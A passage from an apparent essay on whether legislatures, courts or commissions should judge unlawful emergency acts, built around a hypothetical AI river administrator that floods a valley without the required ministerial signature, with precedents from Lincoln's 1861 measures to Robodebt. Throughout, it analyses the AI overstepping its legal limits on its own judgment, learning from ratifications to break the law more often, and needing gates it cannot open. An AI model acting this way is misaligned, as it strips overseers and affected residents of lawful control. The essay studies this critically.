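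The reply is logically sound, but it doesn't settle how parliaments or newspapers will respond. Feinberg observed that punishing one person can clear others who were under suspicion. If a government announces that it has condemned and retired the river AI, many people will take this to mean that the minister did nothing wrong. The comparison with Walmart is also imperfect, because the employee can hire a lawyer and tell the court what the manager said. Nobody has a similar interest in defending the AI. The minister and the developer may both benefit from calling it a rogue system, even if they disagree about everything else.

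To guard against this, a ratifying body should publish its findings on the minister, the developer and the AI together, and refuse to issue one on the AI alone. It should also appoint someone to argue the AI's side. That person would check whether the AI had followed its instructions, whether people had ignored its warnings, and whether opening the gates was the right decision after all. The role would not include protecting the AI's interests, if it has any.

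## Should the legislature decide?

A legislature can do more than any other body to decide the legal consequences of the flooding, which findings about the minister, the developer and the AI do not settle. It meets the first condition for ratifying the flooding because it could have authorised it beforehand. It can also change the flood's legal effect and vote money for the valley in the same bill. If voters dislike the result, they can remove its members, which they usually cannot do to judges.

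Gross quotes Lucius Wilmerding's account of how early American statesmen expected this to work. After an officer confesses, Congress investigates, and it has a duty to approve the act if the officer acted honestly and under real necessity. Thomas Jefferson followed this procedure after a British warship attacked the American frigate *Chesapeake* while Congress was in recess. He bought munitions with money Congress had not appropriated, then asked it to approve the spending, and members of all parties broadly accepted his reasoning. His breach involved only money, however, and legislatures have had more trouble with emergency acts that hurt people.

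### The grain embargo of 1766

After a bad harvest in 1766, food prices rose and people rioted in many English towns. In September, while Parliament was not sitting, William Pitt the Elder's government banned grain exports by royal proclamation, even though a statute allowed them. When Parliament met, the opposition attacked the ban as unconstitutional. Ministers defended it as indispensable, and Lord Camden, the Lord Chancellor, said it was no more than "forty days' tyranny".

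Horace Walpole's memoirs, in the edition on Project Gutenberg, date the first debate to 11 November and place the indemnity bill a few weeks later. The bill originally protected only the officials who had enforced the ban. The opposition complained that it left out the ministers who had advised the ban, and the final act covered both. Parliament conceded in the preamble that the law did not justify the ban, but called the ban necessary for the safety of the king's subjects.

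Parliament therefore indemnified everyone involved within about three months, and put on record that ministers had broken the law. The legislature did well here, in large part because the opposition would not let the government call the ban lawful. The process was less accountable to voters. The House of Commons did not publish official lists of members' votes until 1836, so a voter who objected to the indemnity had no official way to learn which members had supported it.

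### Lincoln and the Prize Cases

The American Civil War began in April 1861, while Congress was away. Abraham Lincoln called out the militia, enlarged the army and navy, blockaded Southern ports, and allowed commanders to suspend habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a court review the detention. When Congress met on 4 July, he told it he had taken these measures "whether strictly legal or not" and trusted it to ratify them.

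Congress ratified only some of Lincoln's measures in 1861. Civil War Encyclopedia's *Congress of the United States, 1861* reprints a resolution that would have approved his measures together, including a suspension of habeas corpus on the Florida coast. The Senate debated the resolution for weeks but never passed it. On 5 August the Senate instead voted 37–5 to add a narrower approval to a bill on soldiers' pay, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. Voteview also records that the House refused, 74–19, to remove the approval.

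The bill became law the next day, less than four months after Lincoln's first proclamation. It "legalized and made valid" his orders about the army, navy, militia and volunteers, as if the U.S. Congress had authorised them beforehand. The section does not mention the blockade or habeas corpus. Congress did not protect officials from lawsuits over wartime arrests until 1863, and Gross notes that the Supreme Court upheld that protection in 1884.

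In the *Prize Cases* (1863), the owners of ships and cargoes that the navy had captured argued that Lincoln's blockade was unlawful. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to four. Justice Robert Grier wrote that a civil war exists as a matter of fact and that Lincoln had to meet it without waiting for Congress "to baptize it with a name", so the blockade was lawful from the start. He added that if Lincoln had needed Congress's approval, the act of August 1861 would "perfectly cure the defect". The owners objected that this made the law retroactive. Grier replied that the objection might carry some weight in a criminal trial, but not in a court applying international law.

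Justice Samuel Nelson wrote for the four dissenters. He accepted that Lincoln could fight the rebels with the whole army and navy. But he thought only Congress could create a legal state of war, in which the navy could seize a loyal citizen's ship because of where the owner lived. Congress could have met within thirty days. In Nelson's view, captures made before it recognised the war on 13 July were void, and ratification could not make them valid, because a merchant who traded lawfully in May could then lose a ship under a law passed in August.

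The Prize Cases are weaker authority for ratification than they appear, because Grier had already found the blockade lawful and did not need Congress's approval to decide the case. His reasoning also depends on the law of war, which does not apply to a river authority. Nelson's argument fits the flood better, since a vote the following month would take away a protection the valley's residents had when the gates opened.

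### Andrew Jackson's fine

Congress took 29 years to deal with the fine that Andrew Jackson paid for contempt of court in New Orleans. By January 1843 his supporters had a bill before the Senate to repay it. Two senators on the committee that examined the bill agreed that Jackson should be repaid but disagreed about why. John Berrien, for the majority, wanted wording that would not imply that an officer could lawfully impose martial law. Robert Walker wanted Congress to call the payment an indemnity because Jackson's conduct had been "not merely excusable, but justifiable". In the House a year later, the Illinois congressman Douglass argued in *Fine on General Jackson* that Jackson had not violated the Constitution at all.

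Voteview's *28th Congress > Senate > Vote 21* records a 30–16 vote on 14 February 1844 to advance the refund bill, which became law two days later. The one-sentence statute, printed in the U.S. Congress' *Acts of the Twenty-Eighth Congress of the United States*, repaid the $1,000 with interest at 6 percent a year, about $2,733 in total, and contains nothing about whether Jackson had acted lawfully.

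That silence let members with incompatible views vote for the same bill, but it makes the refund almost useless as a judgement. By the time the act passed, Jackson had served two terms as president, and the judge who fined him had been dead for more than twenty years. The act gave nothing to the state legislator whom Jackson had jailed for criticising him in a newspaper. The Historic New Orleans Collection's *The Hero in Twilight* reports that Jackson did not apologise and said he would be just as bold in similar circumstances. It also quotes the historian James Parton, who thought that Jackson had kept martial law in force two months too long, a point on which Congress could have made a finding but did not.

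### Phillips v Eyre

In October 1865 a protest at the courthouse in Morant Bay, Jamaica, turned into an uprising. The governor, Edward Eyre, declared martial law over part of the island. A royal commission reported the following year that his forces had killed more than 400 people, flogged about 600 and burned about 1,000 homes. Within weeks of the killings, before that report, the colony's legislature passed an act to indemnify those who had suppressed the uprising in good faith. The act protected Eyre, who assented to it as governor. The size of the majority that passed it hardly matters, since fewer than one Jamaican in a hundred could vote for the assembly.

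A Jamaican named Phillips sued Eyre in England for assault and false imprisonment, and lost. In *Phillips v Eyre* (1870), Justice Willes explained that a right to sue comes from the law of the place where the wrong happened. If that law later extinguishes the right, an English court will not revive it. He agreed that retroactive laws are generally suspect, but thought a legislature could reasonably protect people who had broken the law for the public good in an emergency. He also rejected the objection that Eyre had been a judge in his own cause, because the indemnity was the legislature's act and not the governor's alone.

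Willes ruled on whether the legislature had the power to pass the indemnity, not on whether it used that power well. The assembly forgave the conduct before anyone had investigated it, and the commission later found that the punishments had been excessive. Agency law would not let a principal ratify on so little knowledge, but a legislature can waive that safeguard by passing a statute.

### Can a majority judge its own side?

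Jamaica was an extreme case, but parliamentary governments have a milder version of the same problem. The minister who put an AI in charge of the river usually belongs to the party that controls the legislature. If a vote to condemn the flood might bring down the government, members of that party would be voting on their own jobs. Canada's House of Commons, for example, voted largely along party lines on emergency powers in 2022. Separate elections for president and Congress don't remove the problem. Lincoln's party controlled Congress in August 1861, and most members from the blockaded states had left.

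Members may also approve an act because they are frightened or relieved. The Senate voted on Lincoln's measures two weeks after the Union army lost at Bull Run, about a day's march from Washington. Five senators voted against the approval when it came up separately, but once it was in the soldiers' pay bill, members could reject it only by rejecting the pay as well. In the flood case, the legislature might meet in the city that stayed dry because the valley flooded, and at most a few of its members would represent the valley.

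The residents' most practical worry is that a legislature would take away their right to sue. Britain's Parliament did this to Burmah Oil a century after the Jamaican act. British forces had destroyed the company's installations in 1942 to keep them from the Japanese, and in 1964 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the government owed compensation. Parliament then passed the War Damage Act 1965, which abolished the claim retroactively. Much like the valley's residents, the company had suffered a loss for everyone else's benefit, but compensating it would have been expensive.

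The usual answer to the partisan problem is to require a supermajority, as in Ackerman's escalating majorities for emergency powers. This would give the opposition some control over the verdict. But supermajorities are a poor defence against fear, which tends to produce large majorities. The Senate vote on Lincoln's measures was 88 percent in favour, while the vote on Jackson's refund was 65 percent, one vote short of two-thirds. A two-thirds rule would therefore not have slowed Congress's wartime approval of Lincoln's measures, but it would have blocked Jackson's refund, a small payment to a retired general.

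Delaying the vote would probably do more to address fear. The legislature could pay for emergency housing at once, then wait a few months for independent engineers to report before voting on the flood itself. It should also set a date for the vote, or a government with something to hide could postpone it for years.

Free votes, in which parties do not instruct their members, would reduce the influence of party loyalty, though a minister could still reward supporters and punish opponents afterward. A secret ballot would protect members better, but it would hide their votes from the public, and accountability to voters is one of the main reasons for choosing a legislature.

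Guaranteed compensation is the most useful of these reforms because it doesn't depend on members' motives. The flood statute could bar any ratification or indemnity from taking effect until the state has paid the residents' full losses, as assessed by someone outside the legislature. Unless the constitution also protected property, a later majority could repeal that rule, but it would have to do so openly. Compensation would also prevent a majority in the city from approving the flood for free.

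The legislature should vote separately on the money, on the legal effect of each act, and on blame. Congress's one-sentence refund shows how easily a legislature can approve a payment instead of making a judgement that nobody was willing to make. Legislatures seem well suited to the first two votes but are much less suited to the third, because they would have to blame the minister and sometimes themselves.

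### Can members understand what the AI did?

Members of Parliament in 1766 could understand without a specialist why a government might ban grain exports during a food shortage. Legislators may need a specialist's help to judge a decision by an AI that manages a river system, because the decision may depend on a forecast built from hundreds of gauges and a model that its developer only partly understands.

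Members mainly need to know how likely the levee was to fail, what else could have saved the city, and whether anybody could have reached a minister. Engineers can answer those questions without explaining the AI. Members also need to know why the system chose to open the gates before they decide whether to leave it in charge, and that is harder to explain.

O'Keefe proposes that the US Congress create its own office of AI experts so that it need not rely on information from the executive branch. The office would have majority, minority and shared nonpartisan staff, and a secure environment where members could try out systems. He designed it to help Congress approve AI systems before deployment, but it would be just as useful after deployment. The minority staff would be especially valuable after the flood, since they would have a reason to look for evidence that the minister's party would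 prefer to overlook.

Those experts and the members' own staff may use AI too. Suppose the model running the river also summarises the evidence for the legislature. If it relied too heavily on a faulty gauge during the storm, it may do so again when it writes the briefing, and members would learn very little from the agreement between the two analyses. Two independent reviewers who each miss an error 20 percent of the time will both miss it only 4 percent of the time. If they always miss the same errors, that figure stays at 20 percent, and the second review raises confidence without catching anything more.

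A legislature can reduce this risk by using a different developer's model, though models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes. People should check the central facts against the original gauge readings and telephone records. Each briefing should also state which AI systems helped write it, so members know when two documents have the same source.

### Does approving one act license every copy?

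Legislators often hope that an approval will not become a precedent, but it often does. Berrien's committee tried to keep anyone from reading Jackson's refund as an endorsement of martial law. But in June 1863 Lincoln defended his own military arrests in a public letter to Erastus Corning and other New York Democrats. He told the story of Jackson's arrests in New Orleans and pointed out that Congress had later repaid the fine.

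It took 19 years for a president to use the refund in this way. Thirty river authorities that run the same model could react to a ratification within a day, if their systems can search the news or if the developer adds the statute to their training data. The thirty copies would probably draw the same conclusion from the vote, whereas human officials would disagree about what it meant and some would be too cautious to rely on it.

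At the earlier rates of 30 storms a year on each river and 2 unlawful acts in every 1,000 storms, the thirty authorities would together see about two unlawful acts a year. If the ratification made the copies five times as willing to break the law, there would be nine. They might also happen at the same time, since one storm can cross several valleys and every copy there can receive the same misleading forecast. No legislature could investigate and debate each one properly.

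If an AI administrator breaks the law only when it predicts approval, every ratification would make it more willing to act illegally, because the vote is good evidence of what the legislature will approve. This would be true even if the ratifying act stated that it covers one flood on one night and authorises nothing else. That precaution would be enough for a system that follows statutes strictly.

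Before it votes, the legislature should ask whether it would want every copy to open the gates in the same conditions. If so, it should write those conditions into an emergency power and debate them with the people in all thirty valleys. If not, it can still compensate the residents and excuse anyone who acted in good faith, but it should also require the authorities to fit their gates with locks the AI cannot open.

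## Should the courts decide?

The valley's residents may have too few votes to sway a legislature, but any one of them can sue. A judge must then answer the claim with published reasons, even if the government would rather not revisit the flood.

Courts sometimes protect people whom almost no politician would defend. In the Supreme Court of Israel's *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999), nine judges considered whether the security service could shake suspects violently, or tie them to low, tilted chairs with sacks over their heads. Terrorist attacks had killed 121 people in just over two years. One petitioner was serving five life sentences for crimes including his part in a café bombing that killed three women. The judges still ruled the methods unlawful.

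Courts also have better ways of settling disputed facts, because each side can challenge the other's witnesses and documents. But this only works if the parties produce evidence. The security service did not describe its methods in open court, and the petitioners opposed the state's offer to do so behind closed doors. The judges therefore relied on the petitioners' account, which the state mostly did not deny. A developer that treats its model as a trade secret could leave a court with similar gaps in the evidence after the flood.

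Even independent judges aren't neutral about their own power. Barber and Vermeule (2016), in *The Exceptional Role of Courts in the Constitutional Order*, point out that judges who rule on the limits of judicial authority are judging their own cause, much as a legislature does when it judges its own side. This objection to letting courts decide has little force when a family sues over a flooded house, but more when a government asks judges to set the constitution aside.

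### Making the officer pay

In December 1799, during an undeclared naval war with France, Captain George Little of the US Navy captured a Danish merchant ship, the *Flying Fish*, which he suspected was American. A statute allowed the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports, but the *Flying Fish* was sailing from one. The navy secretary had ordered Little to seize ships sailing in either direction, because smugglers could easily evade the statute as Congress had written it. The trial judge returned the ship but refused damages, but an appeal court awarded $8,504, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's report of the case.

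In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Little v. Bareme* (1804), Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that he had at first thought the orders Little had followed should protect him from paying damages, but his colleagues changed his mind. He concluded that orders could not "legalize an act which, without those instructions, would have been a plain trespass." Little was liable even though he had acted in good faith.

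In January 1807 Congress told the Treasury to cover Little's damages, interest and charges (*Private Acts of the Ninth Congress of the United States*). Pfander and Hunt (2010), in *Public Wrongs and Private Bills*, find that Congress reimbursed officers fairly routinely before the Civil War. Courts decided whether the officer had broken the law, and Congress decided whether the public should bear the cost. Pfander and Hunt contrast this with modern American law on officials' immunity, under which judges often avoid ruling on whether the official acted lawfully.

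The older arrangement would suit the valley's residents, who would get both a finding and a payment. Little's case is an imperfect precedent for the flood because he never pleaded necessity and thought he was following the law. But Marshall enforced the statute as written even though he agreed that the navy's reading would have made it more effective. An AI's forecast that ignoring the signature rule will leave more people better off is no better as a legal excuse than the navy's reading was.

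This arrangement works only if there is an officer to sue, as there was with Captain Little. Americans of the time generally could not sue the federal government without its consent, so they sued the officer who had wronged them. If a government replaces the officer with an AI, the residents lose that defendant. They might sue an engineer who was on duty, but that engineer may not have done anything.

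Many legislatures have since allowed people to sue the state directly, though often with exceptions. A US statute of 1928 shields the federal government from liability for flood damage, although owners may still claim compensation for a taking of their property. Before a government gives an AI control of gates, the legislature should therefore make sure that people can sue the authority, or the state behind it, for what the AI does.

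### Excusing a person without approving a policy

The Israeli judges had a second way of dealing with necessity. Israeli criminal law excuses an act that was immediately necessary to save someone from serious harm, if there was no alternative. The government argued that if a court could excuse an investigator who used force to find a ticking bomb, the security service could also write rules in advance about when to use force.

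The Supreme Court of Israel accepted the first half of this argument and rejected the second. It was prepared to assume that an investigator facing prosecution could plead necessity, even if the bomb was set to explode days or weeks later. But it described necessity as an improvised response to an unpredictable event. Excusing someone from punishment does not authorize anyone to do the same thing again. Standing rules for officials govern many future cases, so they need a statute.

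This distinction is very useful for human officials but awkward to apply to an AI administrator. In the flood case, a prosecutor could probably charge only the minister and the developer, and neither of them improvised anything that night. The contract dates from March, so signing it was not an immediate response to the October storm. The system did respond to the storm, but it cannot go to prison, so excusing it would serve no purpose.

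The system's behaviour also looks more like one of the rules that the Israeli judges struck down. If the department told it to open the gates once the chance of levee failure passed 70 percent, the department wrote a standing instruction to break the law. If the system instead acquired this inclination in training, the case is harder to decide. But it would be odd if a department could escape the prohibition by buying a system with a disposition it was not allowed to write down, at least if test results had revealed that disposition.

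The judges quoted the scholars Mordechai Kremnitzer and Re'em Segev, who thought necessity was a poor way to regulate situations that are known and may recur. Floods are a clear example.

The line between an excuse and a policy also blurred in Israel, where interrogators could consult their superiors before acting and so were not improvising much in an emergency. In *Tbeish v. Attorney General* (2018), the Supreme Court of Israel considered the case of Firas Tbeish, on whom interrogators had used what the state called "special means" in 2012. The state said that under internal guidelines, superiors could not authorise these methods but could give their opinion that the methods were immediately necessary to save lives. Tbeish's lawyers replied that this was a decision made in advance, which the 1999 judgment had ruled out. The state said its agents deserved some legal certainty. The court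 dismissed the petition.

### Treating an unlawful act as valid for now

Some courts have gone further and given unconstitutional acts temporary legal force under the doctrine of state necessity. *Unconstitutional Legality* (Peftinas, 2025) traces the doctrine through several countries and explains that it usually applies when obeying the constitution would paralyse the state and the constitution provides no remedy.

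The best-known accepted use is from Cyprus. The 1960 constitution divided power between Greek and Turkish Cypriots, but this arrangement collapsed after fighting broke out in December 1963. In 1964 the remaining members of parliament, all Greek Cypriots, merged the country's two highest courts so that cases could continue. Turkish Cypriot defendants challenged the merger, and the new court upheld it in *Ibrahim*. According to Peftinas, the court required that the necessity be imperative and inevitable, that no other remedy exist, that the measure be proportionate, and that it last only as long as the emergency.

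The conditions are sensible, but the judges who laid them down were deciding whether their own court was lawful. The emergency never quite ended, and the merged court lasted until 2023. Cypriot judges did sometimes refuse to extend the doctrine. In 1986 they rejected parliament's attempt to use it to change the constitution, saying parliament had not shown a great enough need.

The notorious use was in Pakistan. In 1954 the governor-general, Ghulam Muhammad, dissolved the assembly writing the country's constitution, shortly before it could finish a draft that would have reduced his powers. The assembly's president sued, but the Federal Court ruled against him because the law giving judges power to hear the case had never received the governor-general's assent. Neither had any of the 45 other constitutional laws the assembly had passed in seven years, so all of them were void, along with much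 of what the state had based on them.

Ghulam Muhammad tried to validate most of the laws himself, but the court ruled that only an assembly could do that. He then turned to the judges for help, and in 1955 a narrow majority let him validate the laws temporarily on grounds of state necessity. The danger to the legal system was real, but he had helped to create it and had dismissed the only body that could lawfully have removed it. In 1977 Pakistan's Supreme Court used necessity to validate General Zia-ul-Haq's coup, and Zia ruled until his death in 1988.

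A court considering the flood should take from Pakistan's experience the rule that an actor cannot plead necessity if it helped to create the emergency. International law already has a similar rule for states. If the system could have lawfully lowered the river at dusk, or the department had let the on-call rota lapse, the plea should fail or at least carry much less weight.

The doctrine otherwise fits the flood badly. A flooded valley is a catastrophe, but it does not usually threaten the legal order with collapse. Temporary validity could let the authority keep the pumps until the river fell, but it could not cover flooding a valley, because that is not temporary in the sense the doctrine requires.

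The doctrine would be more useful if a court found that the authority never had the power to put an AI in charge. Five years of routine orders on water levels, permits and payments might then be void. A court could keep those orders in force for six months while the legislature decided what to do about them, without approving the order that opened the gates.

### Why a court may never reach the question

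The valley's residents could easily show that the flood harmed them. But if the system had opened the gates unlawfully and the storm had then turned away, leaving the valley dry, nobody would have lost anything. In many countries, nobody would then have standing, the right to bring a case, even though everyone would know that the system ignores the statute.

Israel is generous about who may bring a case. Its court heard petitions from two campaigning organisations and from men whose interrogations had already ended. Other courts are much stricter. Albania's judges never ruled on the merits of Diella's appointment, and in *Starr v. United States* an American appeals court rejected a shareholder's challenge to the government's takeover of the insurer AIG because the claim belonged to the company.

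Courts are also slow. Carl Schmitt wrote that in a race with the executive, judges "will mostly arrive too late", a line Peftinas quotes. The Israeli petitions dated back to 1994, and a Canadian court took almost two years to rule on the emergency powers the government used against protesting truckers in 2022.

Delay damages the evidence as well. Tbeish complained in April 2013, but the official inspector did not question his interrogators until early 2016. By then the prison doctor who had examined him was dead, and a medic did not remember him. The judges who heard the case could examine only the decision not to open a criminal investigation, and the Supreme Court of Israel normally overturns such decisions only for reasons like bad faith or extreme unreasonableness. So the interrogation itself never got a full trial. An AI's records do not fade as human memory does, but a developer can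 overwrite them or retire the model.

A judge who hears a case during an emergency may be afraid to interfere. Greek courts upheld unconstitutional government decrees from 1917 on the principle that the people's safety is the highest law. Greece's top administrative court long held that only the government or parliament could judge whether a decree was needed, and it abandoned that position in 1945, after the war had ended.

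Greece's experience also supports Justice Robert Jackson's argument, in his *Korematsu* dissent, that a court which accepts necessity as a justification turns it into a rule. A new constitution in 1952 gave the government an express power to issue decrees on exceptionally urgent matters. From 1953 to 1966, the government issued an average of 1.4 decrees for every ordinary statute, according to figures Peftinas cites.

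This argument is stronger when the administrator is an AI, because judges have to give reasons. Congress could refund Andrew Jackson's fine without explaining itself, but a judge who upheld the flood would have to say why a 70 percent chance of levee failure was enough. Every department with a similar system could then treat that number as permission. Judges could narrow the precedent later, but only after somebody sued over another flood. The safer course is to declare the flooding unlawful, award compensation, and consider the emergency only when deciding on penalties.

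### A reasonable official or a better forecaster?

A court reviewing an official's decision usually asks whether a reasonable official could have made it, not whether it was the best decision possible. That test is hard to apply to a system with more knowledge than any official could have.

On the earlier figures, comparing only the harms favours opening the gates if the chance of levee failure is above 5 percent. Suppose a competent engineer reading the gauges would have estimated the chance at 30 percent. The system, which had also analysed rainfall and soil data, estimated it at 2 percent but opened the gates anyway. The engineer's standard would excuse this decision, although the system had good reason to think it was wrong. If the two estimates were swapped, the same standard would condemn the system for opening the gates, even though its additional data supported doing so.

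The court should ask what a reasonable decision-maker would have done with the information the system had. It should not simply accept the system's forecast, because a confident but unreliable forecast could then justify anything. The authority should have to prove that the forecast was reliable, since it chose the system and holds the records.

Courts should also make less allowance for pressure when they judge the system. They forgive people some mistakes in a sudden emergency because people are frightened and have no time to think. An AI does not panic, and it could telephone forty offices at once, while a human engineer would have to call them one by one. It would therefore have to search much harder than an engineer for a lawful alternative before a court accepted that none existed.

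Better forecasts can help a court judge how likely the levee was to fail, but not how much risk to impose on 400 families for the benefit of a city. The legislature had given that choice to a minister, and the system had no special competence to make it.

### Should courts defer to an AI that has passed an audit?

Judges may not be able to assess the forecast. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted during deliberations in an environmental case, "when I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, thinks courts have long had this problem with expert government and that AI could either worsen it or help solve it. American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact".

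Caputo proposes that judges check whether an agency has properly audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, instead of deferring to the agency's expertise as such. He calls this "deference to audit". Each agency would keep a Model and System Dossier recording each system's purpose, how the agency tested and monitored it, and which version was in use. A "material-model-change trigger" would specify when an update changes a system so much that the agency has in effect changed the rule it applies and must go through a new procedure.

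The proposal is more practical than examining each decision from scratch, because one audit can cover thousands of decisions. It would also reward a careful minister. If the developer had replaced the model a week before the storm and nobody had tested the new version, the authority's audit would cover a different system, and a court should not defer to the authority.

But Caputo designed the proposal for ordinary administration, and the flood shows its limits. An audit can show that the system predicts river levels well, because rivers rise and fall every week, but levee failures are rare, so auditors have few to check. A system that is wrong in 14 percent of comparable emergencies would still have about a 5 percent chance of judging 20 out of 20 correctly, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. The auditors could add simulated storms, but a court would then have to trust the simulator.

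An audit cannot substitute for the missing signature either. Whether the authority had the power to flood the valley is a question of law, and in 2024 the US Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies on such questions. Deference to the forecast would matter only if the court had already found the act unlawful and was considering necessity as a defense.

The audit could also become an excuse. Suppose it had recorded the 2 unlawful acts in every 1,000 simulated storms, and the auditors had passed the system because its forecasts were excellent. A court that deferred to the whole audit would accept a known rate of lawbreaking that no legislature had approved. The court should defer only on the forecast, if at all, and should treat the recorded breaches as evidence against the minister who read the dossier and left the gates connected.

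## Should an independent commission decide?

A court rules on the claims people bring, and a government can sometimes end an awkward case by giving the claimant what she asked for. A commission of inquiry doesn't need a claimant. The government appoints one or more people, often with a retired judge in charge, to investigate an event and report on it, and they can pursue questions that no party to a lawsuit would raise.

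In Australia, the Royal Commissions Act 1902 lets a commission summon witnesses, question them on oath and demand documents. A commission can also hire lawyers, investigators and technical staff. But it can only report and recommend. After the flood, it could find that the levee would have held anyway and that the minister had ignored a warning, but it could not validate the seizure of the pumps, compensate the residents or fine the developer. Britain's Inquiries Act 2005 bars an inquiry from ruling on anyone's civil or criminal liability, although the facts it reports can make liability fairly obvious.

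### How Robodebt worked

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is a good test of what a commission can add because it is a well-documented case of a government breaking the law through an automated system. However, the system used fixed rules rather than AI, and nobody defended the scheme as an emergency measure.

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earned each fortnight. Robodebt compared the earnings people had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office, often as one figure for the whole year. If the two did not match and the person did not explain why, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the other half. Spread over the year's 26 fortnights, her A$13,000 comes to A$500 a fortnight. The system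 would have treated her as earning A$500 in fortnights when she earned nothing, and could have billed her for benefits she was entitled to.

Officials had previously checked about 20,000 mismatches a year by hand, according to the commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). From September 2016, the system sent 20,000 letters a week. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters to make people respond online. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people.

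### What the commission found that the courts had not

In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not fit the statute. A briefing in February 2015 told ministers that the law would have to change. Within weeks, the Department of Human Services had drafted a cabinet proposal that said no new law was necessary and did not mention averaging.

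Several institutions could have stopped the scheme after that. Members of an administrative tribunal cancelled individual debts because averaging did not prove that the money was owed, but the department corrected only those cases and otherwise ignored the rulings. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme's legality in 2017. Officials first gave him only a new legal opinion in the scheme's favour. When he pressed for the 2014 advice, they gave it to him with a false explanation, and he decided not to raise the scheme's legality in his report. The Ombudsman was independent of both departments, but he relied too heavily on what they told him.

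In 2019 a former welfare recipient, Ms Masterton, asked the Federal Court to declare the scheme unlawful. The department recalculated her debt as zero, then disputed whether a ruling would still serve any purpose. It had done the same on 76 other occasions, according to a government speech in Alison Byrnes' *Question without notice*, a partisan source. The department could not end a second case, brought by Ms Amato, in this way. The government conceded, and that November the court declared that averaged income could not by itself establish a debt. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another A$1.75 billion of debts.

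Two welfare recipients and their lawyers ended Robodebt almost three years before the royal commission began. The court did not have to decide who had known that the scheme was unlawful, and the government settled a class action in 2020 on the day the trial was due to start. If a court awarded the valley's residents full compensation for the flood, it might likewise never examine whether the authority's lawyers had warned the minister two years earlier.

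The commission did ask, issuing 380 formal demands for information or documents, obtaining more than 958,000 documents and hearing 115 witnesses. Its head was Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, and it had a budget of about A$30 million, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator. The commission's senior barrister recalls in *Justice for Robodebt* (Greggery, 2023) that he wanted to postpone the first hearing because there were too many unknowns. Holmes refused, telling him, "It's an inquiry. We aren't supposed to know everything."

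The first exhibit was the Solicitor-General's 2019 advice that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government had waived its right to keep that advice confidential. This was probably easier because a new government had taken office in May 2022 and had little reason to protect its predecessor. A commission on the flood might have to investigate a minister who was still in office.

Parliamentary privilege law can prevent even a powerful commission from using publicly available evidence. In 2017, officials told a Senate inquiry that nothing about the calculation of income had changed. Their statement was on parliament's website, but the commission could not use it to show that they had misled the Senate. Greggery thinks this made little difference, because other documents showed the deception. After the flood, though, the minister's first full account might well be a statement to parliament.

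The commission's evidence also helped the victims. The New Daily (2025) reports that their lawyers said this evidence had not been available in the 2020 class action. They planned to use it in a new one to argue misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong involving deliberate abuse of power. The government settled that claim too, before the lawyers had filed their full case.

### What followed the findings

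Holmes delivered her report in July 2023. She rejected as untrue part of the evidence given by Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. The Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra* quotes her finding that another minister, Stuart Robert, had cited statistics "which he knew could not be right". The Goulburn Post reported her finding that a third, Alan Tudge, had used the media to discourage criticism. Holmes also found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the Department of Human Services, had told staff that the method of assessing income had not changed, although she knew it had.

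A sealed chapter referred Morrison, Campbell and four other officials to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. Its head, Paul Brereton, had declared a conflict of interest over one of the six. The *Inspector’s Report into the National Anti-Corruption Commission’s decision not to investigate referrals* (2024) dealt mainly with what he did after declaring it. The Inspector of the NACC found that he had engaged in misconduct, and the decision was then reversed, according to AAP.

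The second attempt took until March 2026. NACC (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had misled colleagues preparing the cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared the other four officials of corruption. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court.

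That outcome reflects a common rule in inquiries, which is that people must answer questions but prosecutors usually cannot use the answers against them. A legislature that wants a full account of the flood may therefore have to accept fewer convictions. The NACC also questioned its witnesses in private, partly to protect any future trial. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* objects that publicity need not prevent a conviction, since several New South Wales politicians went to prison after testifying at public corruption hearings.

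Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, says that the corruption inquiry cleared him of misleading cabinet. The inquiry asked whether particular acts were corrupt under its statute, which was a narrower question than Holmes had asked. But it blamed the departments for his failure to realise their advice was misleading, whereas Holmes had referred him for knowingly allowing cabinet to be misled. Two independent bodies with much of the same evidence seem to have disagreed about what he knew.

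The victims got mixed results. In Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), Felicity de Somerville, who lost A$11,500 from her bank account overnight, calls the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising". Greggery says vindication mattered to people whom ministers and officials had publicly contradicted for years.

Holmes made 57 recommendations, including an auditor for automated decision systems and public explanations of how they work (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023)). The government counts 56 and says it accepted them all, at least in principle. It leaves out the last one, which would have made cabinet documents easier to obtain.

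Governments can also accept a recommendation without carrying it out. In October 2025 Australia's information commissioner examined 23 agencies with legal power to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. The Ombudsman has since criticised an algorithm that sets funding for older people's home care and that human assessors cannot overrule, even when they think it is clinically wrong. He found that the department responsible had not followed the Robodebt recommendations on transparency, according to UA.News' *Омбудсман Австралії назвав алгоритм оцінки догляду за літніми несправедливим*.

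### Three kinds of investigator

A government could also have a permanent body, like those that examine air crashes, investigate the flood, or it could rely on private evaluators invited by the developer.

| | Commission for one case | Standing accident investigator | Evaluator invited by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who appoints it?** | Usually the government, after the event | The government or legislature, before the event | The developer |
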